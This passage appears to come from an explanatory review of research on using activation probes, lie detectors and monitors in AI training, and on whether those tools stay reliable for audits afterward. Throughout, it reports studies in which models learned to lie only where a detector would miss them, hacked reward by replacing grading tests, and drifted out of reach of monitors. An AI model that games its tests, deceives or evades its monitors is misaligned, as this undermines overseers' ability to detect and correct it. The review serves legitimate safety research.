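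Neither gain was statistically significant when the researchers counted one solution per problem. The two designs seem safe, but they depend on a program that checks whether answers are correct, and developers mostly want probes for tasks that have no such program.

A probe can also help without supplying any reward. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies an answer's gradient by R − b, where R is the reward and the baseline b is an estimate of the average reward for that prompt. If b doesn't depend on the answer y, subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because

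E[ b ∇log π(y) ] = b ∇Σ π(y) = 0,

since the probabilities always add up to 1. A good baseline only reduces the noise. If a probe supplies b, the model gains nothing by raising the probe's score.

Yeung and Ramaswamy proposed this use but didn't test it. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*. For each prompt, they sampled two answers and used a probe to predict each answer's baseline from the activations on the other. With this method, Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1 on 17 tests, compared with 56.8 with DAPO, a strong standard method. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.9, compared with 48.0 with DAPO. The researchers retrained the probe throughout, and its predictions stayed about as accurate as at the start.

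The baseline needs to be independent of the answer being scored. When Choi and colleagues predicted each baseline from the same answer's activations, the average score in mathematics fell from 50.1 to 40.7. A baseline predicted this way varies with the answer, so subtracting it penalises the model for whatever raises the probe's prediction.

The evidence for the collapse comes from only two training runs, with one very small model, one game and one reinforcement learning algorithm. Yeung and Ramaswamy didn't try the probe as a reward on their larger model. A collapse also isn't inevitable. Prasad and colleagues' hallucination probes improved a much larger model's corrections, though extra rules and a frozen copy of the model protected the probes.

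### Lie detectors in preference training

How accurate a detector must be depends partly on how much the model can gain from the detector's mistakes. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a case in which the gain was large. They imagined a developer with cheap human labellers, who prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice it, and expensive ones, who always notice. A lie detector reads each response and sends suspicious ones to the expensive labellers.

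The dataset contained about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful response and a lie that contradicts the background. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The detector was a plain probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was trained on 5% of the data and had an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.90 for a detector built from 1,598 SAE features with labels about deception.

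The simulated labellers valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. They preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. By the researchers' formula, they should prefer a detected lie to the truth about 12% of the time, although the researchers put the figure at 5%. The detector influenced only these labels. The researchers then trained the model on the labellers' choices, once with DPO and once with GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and a reward model, here trained on the same choices, scores them.

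If the detector's recall is t, a lie is worth on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

This is less than 1, the value of the truth, whenever t is above one third. A model that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should therefore become honest with even a fairly poor detector. But models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of responses when recall was below about 70%, so they must have learned something about which lies the detector would miss. At a recall above 90% they were mostly honest. One model trained with a detector that had 95% recall lied in 8% of responses, and another trained with 57% recall lied in 93%. Models explicitly rewarded for evading activation monitors have evaded some monitor designs but not others.

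DPO was much less sensitive to recall. At realistic recall levels, DPO-trained models lied in fewer than 25% of responses, and in 15% when recall was 82%. The original model lied in 22%, mostly when the background told it to or the lie was harmless. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. With GRPO, the model can try many responses and learn which ones get the highest reward, while DPO provides only one pair of responses per question. Learning more from the labels is harmful here because they reward undetected lies. For the same reason, a more capable reward model raised the recall needed for honesty.

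False alarms can also do damage. In a version without the expensive labeller, the researchers penalised every flagged response, including honest ones the detector had flagged by mistake. In preliminary results, lying became less common as the detector's recall rose to 90%, then more common again as false alarms increased.

GPT-4o judged whether each response was a lie and agreed with people in 91% of cases, so some of the lies counted in the most honest models may be judging errors. The labellers were simulated, and every lie contradicted information in the prompt. Detecting lies about the outside world would be harder, and the 70% and 90% thresholds may not apply there.

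### Penalising reward hacking

A model is reward hacking when it earns the reward without doing the intended task. In *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 post, Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda compare ways to prevent this. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the tests that graded its code. The original model almost never used the loophole, but after 200 steps of training without precautions, it used it in 79% of its answers.

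The researchers trained a probe on the original model's activations, using examples of hacking and of ordinary answers to similar problems. In one approach, they penalized every answer the probe flagged by an amount equal to the reward for a correct solution. In another, called screening, they left flagged answers out of the weight update. They did three training runs with each approach.

With the penalty, hacking fell to 0%, although the probe classified only about 80% of answers correctly during training. An artificial monitor, made by flipping 10% of the true labels at random, was more accurate but failed to prevent hacking in one run of three. Screening with the probe also failed to prevent hacking in one run. A language-model judge that was about 50% accurate still gave some protection as a penalty, probably because its recall was 85% to 95%. However, its many false alarms reduced the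 model's programming ability. Across all the monitors, lower accuracy during training was associated with worse programming afterwards.

Three runs were too few to establish that probe penalties work. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used ten runs of 400 steps and a probe trained on other kinds of data, and the penalty failed in most of the runs. A probe trained on examples of the same loophole did suppress hacking, as in the earlier post. But they tested that probe only on a somewhat easier set of problems, so the better training data may not explain the whole improvement. The probe's readings also shifted in some runs where the model's behaviour stayed good, which is a problem for reusing it in an audit.

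In the new results, artificial monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made random mistakes did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Real probes make consistent mistakes, which do more damage in training than random ones. A probe's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well a penalty will work, unless the developer also knows what kind of answers the probe gets wrong.

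Wong and colleagues also found that small or rare penalties didn't stop hacking. With the strongest penalty, which was twice the reward for a correct solution and grew with the probe's score, the model ended up writing almost no correct solutions in 40% of runs.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, had more success with a direction that they hadn't trained on any examples of hacking. They took it from pairs of sentences about other subjects, in which one sentence described exploiting a measure and the other doing the job properly. For each answer with an above-average score on this direction, they multiplied the reward by

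1 − ασ(z),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the average for that prompt. If α = 1, the multiplier is always positive, so a successful hack still earns something, and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, hacked in 84% of its answers. If α = 2, the multiplier is negative for every above-average answer, so hacks with high scores lose reward. Hacking then fell to 24.9%, compared with 99.9% without the method, and from 78.9% to 15.1% in a small Llama model. A penalty from a language-model judge was nearly as effective, at 31.6% and 23.6%.

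Phi-4-mini also kept more of its programming ability. Without the loophole, it solved 12.0% of test problems, compared with 1.2% for the version trained with no precautions and 15.2% for a version that never had the loophole. The method description places the reading at the end of the prompt, where it would be the same for every answer and z would always be zero, so the researchers presumably read a later token.

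### Limits on drift from the starting model

A KL penalty can keep a model away from the unusual answers that a probe misclassifies. Cundy and Gleave varied the penalty's strength, β, in their GRPO experiments. When the detector's recall was about 70%, models lied undetected in roughly 90% of responses with β below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as β increased. When recall was about 90%, β made much less difference. A developer whose detector has lower recall therefore depends more on the KL penalty.

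The penalty preserves whatever the reference model does. It helped in this experiment because the reference model, which had been through supervised fine-tuning on the labellers' preferred responses, rarely lied. With a dishonest reference model, the same penalty would presumably slow the change to honesty. A penalty that is too weak may achieve nothing, and Yeung and Ramaswamy's runs collapsed despite a penalty.

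Developers can also limit how far the model's predictions drift on only part of the text. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a KL penalty that applies to the model's predictions of the prompt tokens and leaves the model free to change its answers. On three tasks where ordinary training led to hacking in up to 100% of answers, this penalty kept hacking below 3%, and the model solved at least as many problems correctly. The method needs no detector, so the model has no detector score to exploit. However, it assumes that learning to hack changes how the model represents the task, which may not be true of every unwanted behaviour.

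### An honest way to earn the reward

Whether cheating pays also depends on how often an honest attempt succeeds. In the programming experiments, a correct solution earned 3.5 points, wrong but valid code earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time and its errors are random. A successful hack earns on average

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8,

and an honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns

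0.5 + 3s − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2 + 3s.

At a success rate of 35%, honesty earns 1.25 and is clearly better. At 20%, which was the model's success rate on the standard problems before training, the two are equal. The same monitor can therefore be good enough for easy problems but inadequate for hard ones.

Wong and colleagues tested this by changing the difficulty of the problems. Without any monitor, the model learned to hack in all ten runs on the standard problems, but in only six of ten on an easier set, where its initial success rate was 49%. When hacking appeared on the easier set, it began about 70 steps later on average. Training for twice as long on that set changed the results little, so the easier problems seem to have done more than delay the hacking.

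To separate the supply of honest reward from the difficulty of the problems, Wu and Tang kept the problems the same and limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models turned to hacking. With no limit, Phi-4-mini never turned to successful hacking on the easier problems, but the Llama model, which solved fewer of them, still did.

Easier problems don't always help. Wong and colleagues also rewarded a model for writing detailed, accurate biographies, and it learned to invent facts because extra detail raised its reward more than the errors lowered it. The probe had a recall of 68% on its own training data but only about 30% on the facts the model invented during its training. Combining a lower probe threshold, screening of flagged answers and easier biography subjects reduced hacking by only 9 points, and the easier subjects slightly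 weakened the effect. A more capable language-model judge with a lower threshold, used with the same easier subjects, reduced hacking by 86 points.

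## Whether the features can still audit the trained model

Suppose a probe flagged 12 of every 100 answers as deceptive before training and flags only 3 afterwards. Training may have made the model more honest. Or the model may deceive as often as before but represent deception differently, so that the probe's direction no longer detects it. The model may also now write a different kind of text, such as longer answers, on which the probe was never accurate. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a developer can't determine which from the flag rate alone.

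A detector can fail on new text even when the model stays the same. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four models and set each threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts from OR-Bench. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) describes a probe for tool calls that kept an AUROC of 0.982 from one saved version of a model to the next. On a different dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.770 for one model and 0.711 for another.

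Changing the text around the relevant passage can also make a probe perform worse. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe had an F1 of 0.77 to 0.83 on activations from the prompt it was trained with. With an adapted prompt, its F1 fell to between 0.16 and 0.73, depending on the layer and the method. Padding of the same length caused a similar drop, so the extra length may explain much of the loss.

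### Checks that separate the causes

To check whether the trained model is really less deceptive, the developer can have people or a program label 200 answers from each model, independently of the probe. If the share of deceptive answers fell from 12% to 3%, the probe is right. If it is still 12%, the probe is missing most of them, and the developer has to work out whether this is because the text changed or because the representation did.

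A language model can compute activations for any text, including text that another model wrote. The developer can therefore run both models' answers through both models and measure the old probe's recall on the answers labelled deceptive. These invented figures show what each cause would look like:

| Answers written by | Activations computed by | Recall if the text changed | Recall if the representation changed |
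|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | Old model | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Old model | Trained model | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Trained model | Old model | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 0.34 | 0.34 |

In ordinary use the developer sees only the first and last rows, which are the same in both cases. Prasad and colleagues measured the values in the last two rows for their reward probes and found almost no difference, so in their experiment the representation had not moved enough to matter.

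If the representation has changed, the next step is to fit a fresh probe to the trained model's activations. If the fresh probe succeeds where the old one fails, the model still stores the same information, but in a new place. If the fresh probe also fails, either the information is gone or the model now stores it in a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, observed both outcomes in small models. One training objective pushed the model's activations towards reconstructions of them made from written explanations. Fresh probes lost accuracy too, although the model predicted text as well as before. In ordinary continued training, by contrast, old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, but the information was intact. Dingeto recovered it with an affine map, which needs no labels. One runs the same texts through both models and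 finds the matrix A and offset c that minimise

Σ ‖h_old − (A h_new + c)‖².

The old probe then takes A h_new + c as input instead of h_new. This restored the probes in all nine cases. A rotation alone undid only about half of the drift, so the activations had also stretched or shrunk along some directions.

Even a successful fresh probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not be using it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling obligations stated in its prompt fell from 59% to 51%, but a refitted probe for the same information showed no clear trend, so a developer who tracked only the probe would have missed the decline. To find out whether the trained model still uses a feature, a developer has to repeat the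 causal test on that model, because later layers can learn to respond to something else during training.

### How far probes drift in ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations even when no probe is used in training, so a probe that is used in training may lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to its use. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how much loss to expect. Duan trained probes on two models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that a model should refuse. He then updated the models in twelve ways and ran the unchanged probes on the updated models, which gave 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and random seed.

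Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 cases. LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of cases, and a version of LoRA applied to a quantised model did so in 54%. After fine-tuning, about one in seven probes had an AUROC below 0.70. Across all the updates, the share of cases with a drop of 0.05 or more ranged from 8% for the refusal probes to 57% for the privacy probes, possibly because some of the fine-tuning changed how the models handle private information.

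Most of the information that seemed lost had moved. Duan fitted fresh probes in 42 cases, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In a separate test, a label-free map like Dingeto's repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Duan leniently counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half the loss, but typical results were much better. For example, the repaired privacy probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original models.

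Tsatsos found much less damage, even though the models had undergone far more training. He trained his probes on base models, which have learned only to predict text, and applied them to two models developed from each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled by fine-tuning on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model. On XSTest, the probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°.

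The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Duan's refusal probes also used XSTest and were the most stable of his four. Geometry is part of the explanation, since a probe's score depends only on the component of an activation along the probe's direction w, and movement at right angles to w doesn't change it. If the gap between the two groups of prompts had only rotated by 30°, the old probe would have kept cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation. It kept 88% to 98% on the distilled models.

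A loss of that size barely shows in AUROC. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart,

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. Losing a tenth of that separation lowers the AUROC only to about 0.88. The successors' prompts were also slightly easier to separate than the base models', which made up for much of the loss.

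Other studies also find that post-training makes concepts easier to read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that fresh probes for truth made fewer errors on OLMo-3's post-trained versions than on its base version, however many labels the researchers used. So even if a fresh probe is as accurate on the trained model as on the starting model, using a probe in training may have left the concept harder to read than it would otherwise have been. It is better to compare the trained model with one that went through the same training without that probe.

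### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

A probe can stop working at its old threshold even if its AUROC doesn't change. Suppose two harmless answers score 1 and 2, two harmful ones score 4 and 5, and the probe flags any score above 3. If training lowers every score by 2.5, the harmful answers still rank above the harmless ones, so the AUROC is still 1. But the harmful answers now score 1.5 and 2.5, so the probe no longer flags them.

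Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in 16 public model updates, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet no probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.006. The developers had not trained these models against the probes.

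An auditor can correct the threshold by rescoring a stored set of harmless prompts after each update and moving the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them. This restores the false-alarm rate without new labels, but measuring how many harmful prompts the probe now catches requires labelled harmful prompts. Auditors should reset the threshold before drawing any conclusion from a probe flagging fewer answers after training.

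### SAE features after fine-tuning

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model still work well on the fine-tuned model by the usual measure, which is how accurately they reconstruct its activations. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that SAEs trained on a base model reconstructed the chat model's activations almost as well as SAEs trained on the chat model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports the same result, except at the deepest layer, for a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

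*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of changing the text and changing the model separately, using SAEs trained on six base models from three families. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations, with the model unchanged, increased the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model on the same conversations added only another 2% to 3%.

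Reconstruction was good even though the chat models' active features differed greatly from the base models'. Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through each base model and its chat version, and examined the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the two activations differed most. On these tokens, the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either was between 0.1 and 0.5. If 100 features were active in each model, a ratio of 0.1 would mean that only about 18 were the same.

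This matters for anyone who chose their features before training. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests as opposed to harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. The two lists shared only five features. The researchers combined each list into a single direction and added it to the chat model's activations on harmless requests. The chat model's direction made it refuse about half of these requests, while the base model's direction made it refuse fewer than 5%. An auditor who had picked refusal features on the base model would have been monitoring mostly the wrong ones, although the SAE itself still worked.

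Reconstruction can also make the damage look worse than it is. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) examines models trained repeatedly on their own output. In Gemma, the SAE's reconstructions drifted strongly in deeper layers, but tests of the features' usefulness, such as probing and targeted edits, showed no equally strong or lasting decline. Auditors therefore have to retest the specific features they rely on.

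### Training against toxicity probes

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a model with probes and then tested three kinds of probe on it. The training probes had supplied the training signal. The held-out probes came from separate examples and were not used in training. The retrained probes were fitted from scratch to the trained model's activations.

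The model, Gemma-3-1B without safety training, replied to toxic comments from an online discussion dataset, and a text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not. The researchers trained each probe on 500 labelled replies, using the average activation over each reply at one layer. Ten probes trained on different examples pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. The researchers hoped this would make it hard to evade all of them at once.

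Their preference method used DPO. For each of 10,000 comments, the model wrote five replies. The reply with the lowest probe score became the chosen answer, and the one with the highest became the rejected answer. One version used a single probe and another averaged ten. A control used the text classifier's scores instead.

Their supervised method instead aimed to let the model learn from toxic text without becoming toxic. They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments with the penalty λp described earlier, using a frozen probe. When they used ten probes, they rotated through them one at a time, which had worked better than averaging them or picking one at random. The control had no penalty.

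Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. The table gives the toxicity rate and the probes' AUROC after training:

| Method | Toxic replies (%) | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
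| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Surprisingly, the probes did worst after DPO with the text classifier, which used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe scores favors keeping the features that distinguish chosen from rejected replies. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because DPO passed no gradient through the probe and the model learned only from pairs of texts in every version. Any real difference must therefore come from which replies the pairs contained.

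The text used to test the probes may explain this result. The classifier that chose the control's training pairs also labelled the replies for the probe tests. After the control was trained against that classifier, the replies still labelled toxic may have been mostly borderline cases, which any probe would find hard to separate from the rest. The researchers could check this by running one fixed set of labelled replies through all the trained models, but they don't report doing so. The toxicity column also favours the control, because the same classifier chose its training pairs and scored its replies.

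In supervised fine-tuning, the single probe used in training scored 0.942, compared with 0.974 in the control, while the retrained probes scored 0.973. This would be expected if the penalty had moved toxicity slightly away from the probe's direction. Wehner and Fritz also think that training lowered all the scores together and mostly kept their order, so a new threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

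The penalty achieved little, though. Each toxicity rate came from 100 test comments, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies and could easily be chance. Strengthening the penalty barely helped. With ten probes in rotation, toxicity was 37% at λ = 1 and 34% at λ = 1,000, compared with 40% without a penalty.

Wehner and Fritz conclude that a large set of probes is mostly unnecessary if the developer can retrain a probe afterwards. The supervised results support this better than the DPO results, in which ten probes did better than one after training. The researchers ran each method only once and describe the results as noisy. They also can't tell whether DPO removed the model's tendency to be toxic or only made its replies politer.

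### Labels for a fresh probe

Retraining worked for toxicity because anyone can read a reply and judge whether it is toxic. Many of the behaviours people want probes to detect are hard to judge by reading replies. For example, if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, an auditor who reads its test answers will label them as good behaviour.

Suppose 100 of a model's answers are deceptive, and the auditor's judge labels 60 of them deceptive and the other 40 honest. A new probe trained on these labels detects the 60 perfectly but scores the 40 like any honest answer. Its AUROC is 1 against the auditor's labels but 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 against the true ones, and it misses 40% of the deceptive answers. More labels from the same judge would not expose the problem. The old probe may have detected those 40 answers before the model was trained, but that doesn't help if its direction no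 longer works.

Auditors have some ways around this, but each relies on an assumption. They can reuse labelled text from before training and run it through the trained model. This is safe for properties of the text itself, such as toxicity, but less safe for deception, because a model that reads someone else's lie isn't lying. Duan's results also suggest that probes on a model's responses are less stable than probes on prompts. In the 12 cases compared, response probes lost 0.082 AUROC and prompt probes lost 0.030.

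The label-free map has a related weakness. It adjusts the trained model's activations to resemble the old model's on the same text. If the trained model has a hidden intention on some of those texts that the old model lacked, that difference counts as drift to be removed. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows from what the fit minimises. The successful repairs in Duan's study all concerned properties that don't depend on what the model intends, such as harmful requests and private information.

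Auditors can also instruct a model to deceive and use the instruction as the label, but the resulting probe may detect the instruction rather than the deception, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* found. MASK, a test of honesty, instead compares the belief a model states when asked with its answer under pressure to say something else, and checks whether the two conflict. This gives labels for lies without assuming that the auditor knows the truth, but only if the model states its beliefs honestly without that pressure.

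### Refreshing a probe during training

If a probe goes out of date as the model changes, a developer can refit it repeatedly and keep training the model. Neel Nanda advises against this because he fears that no simple probe will be able to detect the same concept afterwards.

The commenter who disagreed with Nanda on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguished three outcomes of adding a probe to the loss: the model learns the intended behaviour without changing its representation, the representation changes but a refitted probe can still read it, or it changes to a form that a refitted probe can't read. Nanda is willing to train against a probe once, so he must think the third outcome is fairly unlikely at the start. The commenter argued that observing the second outcome makes another change more likely but gives no particular reason to expect the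 third next, so a second round of training would carry roughly the same risk as the first. The commenter added that a constantly updated probe might even do less harm, because it would keep supplying a useful gradient towards the intended behaviour.

Nanda still expects the added optimisation to make the concept unreadable eventually, and he and the commenter could each be partly right. Suppose each refit carries the same independent 1% risk of z. Then no refit is riskier than the one before, as the commenter argued, but the chance of having reached z after 50 refits is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Real refits are not independent, and the risk at each one could rise, fall or be close to zero, so it has to be measured.

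*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) directly compares keeping probes frozen, updating them after every training step, and discarding them and fitting new ones from scratch after every step. The researchers trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests. Probe scores were the only signal for making the models less harmful, with gradients passing through the probes, and a KL penalty discouraged drift on ordinary requests. Each run lasted 50 steps.

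With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero while the models' score on a test of harmful answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Activations for harmful and harmless text had both moved in the same direction past the probe's threshold, so they were still easy to separate. With updated probes, the models became much less harmful, and by the end the probe's direction had rotated by as much as 90°.

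The researchers then fitted fresh linear probes to the trained models. These are the AUROCs at each model's best layer, which before training were 0.88 for Mistral and 0.89 for Llama:

| Probes during training | Mistral, one linear probe | Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | Llama, one linear probe | Llama, 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Updated after every step | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
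| Refitted from scratch | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Refreshing the probes changed the fresh probes' accuracy by at most 0.01, so over this length of training the results fit the commenter's view better. However, accuracy at the best layer can hold steady while it falls at other layers. When the researchers fitted probes at every layer, they found that some later layers had become harder to read, but only in the runs that refitted the probe from scratch.

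The probes could still detect the concept, but a detection did not mean that the model was behaving harmfully. When asked for something dangerous, the trained models rarely refused. They often reinterpreted the request or produced broken text instead. One answered a request about a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb" dish, and a fresh probe gave the word "bomb" its highest scores in that harmless recipe. Because the text was still about a "bomb", an auditor who relied on those scores could miss the change in behaviour and conclude that the danger remained.

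The same method made Qwen3-14B more honest, raising its MASK score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe. Fresh probes for dishonesty reached 0.98 or 0.99, about the same as before training, but the researchers had fitted and tested them on examples where a model had been told to deceive. On MASK, a probe fitted to the same examples reached only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. The detector was little damaged by training there, but was too inaccurate for an audit even beforehand.

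The refits were reliable because they used the same labelled answers throughout, and the labels described the text. A developer who refitted a probe for hidden intentions would need new labels that stayed correct as the model changed. The experiment was also short. If a developer refitted a probe every hundred steps, as in Nanda's example, 50 refits would take 5,000 steps, and the model would have much longer to adapt between them. Nanda's prediction is about the long run, and the weaker later layers may be an early sign of it.

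## Keeping some interpretability tools out of training

An audit is easier to trust if it uses a tool that was not used in training. Safety researchers disagree about whether developers should reserve all interpretability tools for audits or only some. The answer depends largely on how often different tools miss the same cases.

### The argument for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the objection in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, his list of ways advanced AI could be lethal. He wrote that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly makes a model's thoughts more aligned and partly makes the unaligned ones harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

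The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned this into a rule. An AI produces an output X by some method M, and a technique T lets the developer analyse M. The developer should train only on X, and never on M or T. His reasoning, with each inference written out, is roughly this:

1. Some misbehaviour doesn't show in a model's outputs, so the developer needs T to find it.
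2. A training signal based on T favours any change that improves T's reading.
3. Some of those changes make the model behave better, and others only stop T from detecting the misbehaviour.
4. T's reading can't tell the developer which kind of change has happened.
5. Nothing else can tell the developer either, so training on T destroys the only means of finding the misbehaviour.

Steps 2 and 4 follow from what a training signal is. Step 3 does not specify how much of each change occurs. Mowshowitz expects developers to lose the ability to detect misbehaviour "rapidly", but the experimental results are mixed. After the 50-step runs against harmfulness probes, newly trained probes were as accurate as before. However, misalignment gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training with a penalty on 20 features. Step 5 is the most disputed because it treats interpretability as a single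 tool.

Mowshowitz's evidence comes from monitoring a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before its answer), rather than from interpretability tools. He was responding to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI found that penalising "bad thoughts" in the chain of thought left most of the misbehaviour in place and made it harder to detect, and recommended against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

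*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 post by a researcher at the research group Aether, gives two reasons why training against activations may differ from training against the chain of thought. First, if a computation moves out of the chain of thought, no monitor that reads only the chain of thought can find it. With activations, a developer can hold out probes for other layers or from other training data, and can fit new ones afterwards. Second, people read chains of thought directly but need a tool to read activations, so a probe penalty doesn't make a text that auditors rely on less reliable. The post concedes that a probe penalty also changes what the model writes, which could weaken both reasons.

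A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* drew the opposite conclusion from the same ordering of evidence. The commenter argued that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the activations, but has nothing further back to check after training on activations.

### Indirect pressure

Mowshowitz's ban on training with interpretability techniques extends to indirect uses. If a developer changes anything about training because of what a technique detected, that technique has influenced the model, even if it supplied no gradient or reward.

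Suppose every training run produces a deceptive model, and the audit misses 10% of deceptive models. If a developer starts again after each failed audit without finding the cause, and the audit's errors are independent from run to run, the chance that a deceptive model passes within ten runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Although the developer never trained on the audit, restarting until a model passes selects for a model whose deception the audit misses.

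Banning all indirect pressure would make audits useless, because nobody could act on their findings. When a model fails an audit, developers put less pressure on the audit if they find and correct the cause than if they keep making changes until the warning disappears.

Keeping an interpretability tool out of training doesn't fully protect its reliability. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, training on outputs alone can make the chain of thought less informative, even though the training signal doesn't depend on it. Auditors therefore also have to test a held-out tool on the trained model.

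### The case for studying it anyway

In an essay, Neel Nanda argues against treating internals as a special case. All alignment training optimises some proxy for what the developer wants. By convention, developers train freely on behaviour, avoid training on chains of thought and mostly ignore internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to draw the lines there, and thinks the right place for them depends on facts researchers haven't yet established.

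He also speculates that the damage depends on the concept. Using a model's internals in training to stop it from filling its code with needless error handling would probably do little harm to a deception audit. Using them to prevent reward hacking might do more harm, because a model's representation of cheating may overlap with its representation of deception in general.

Nanda also doubts that the ban currently protects anything very valuable. He knows of no lie detector he trusts, and he thinks the interpretability work in Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, is experimental and that the safety conclusions don't depend on it. This weakens the case for keeping today's tools out of training. It does less to address the worry about future audits, because if a model's concepts have become harder to read, better tools invented later may also fail to read them.

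One objection is that there is nothing to fall back on beyond the activations. Nanda replied that model internals are a large category, so non-linear probes may still work if linear ones fail, and probes for one concept may still work if probes for another fail. He acknowledges that all of these might prove fragile and wants experiments to find out.

### Who has to prove what

Part of the critics' reply concerns what developers will do while those experiments are under way. The same commenter expects them to adopt any technique that helps with capabilities or deployment unless someone has already shown that it makes misbehaviour harder to detect, which the commenter calls an inverted burden of proof. For example, developers might adopt a technique that appears to solve reward hacking according to a detector based on internals, even though nobody has a held-out detector to confirm the result.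 The commenter cites training against chains of thought as a precedent, since Anthropic originally did this and OpenAI had to write a whole paper to establish the danger.

Nanda answered that outsiders could easily run the necessary tests, even if the company selling the technique did not, and that he would probably assign one to a junior researcher. But he said critics would also have to show either that the technique fails at its purpose or that the interpretability it breaks is useful. Showing that the interpretability is useful is hard while audits based on model internals are immature, so critics would bear more of the burden than his offer of research suggests.

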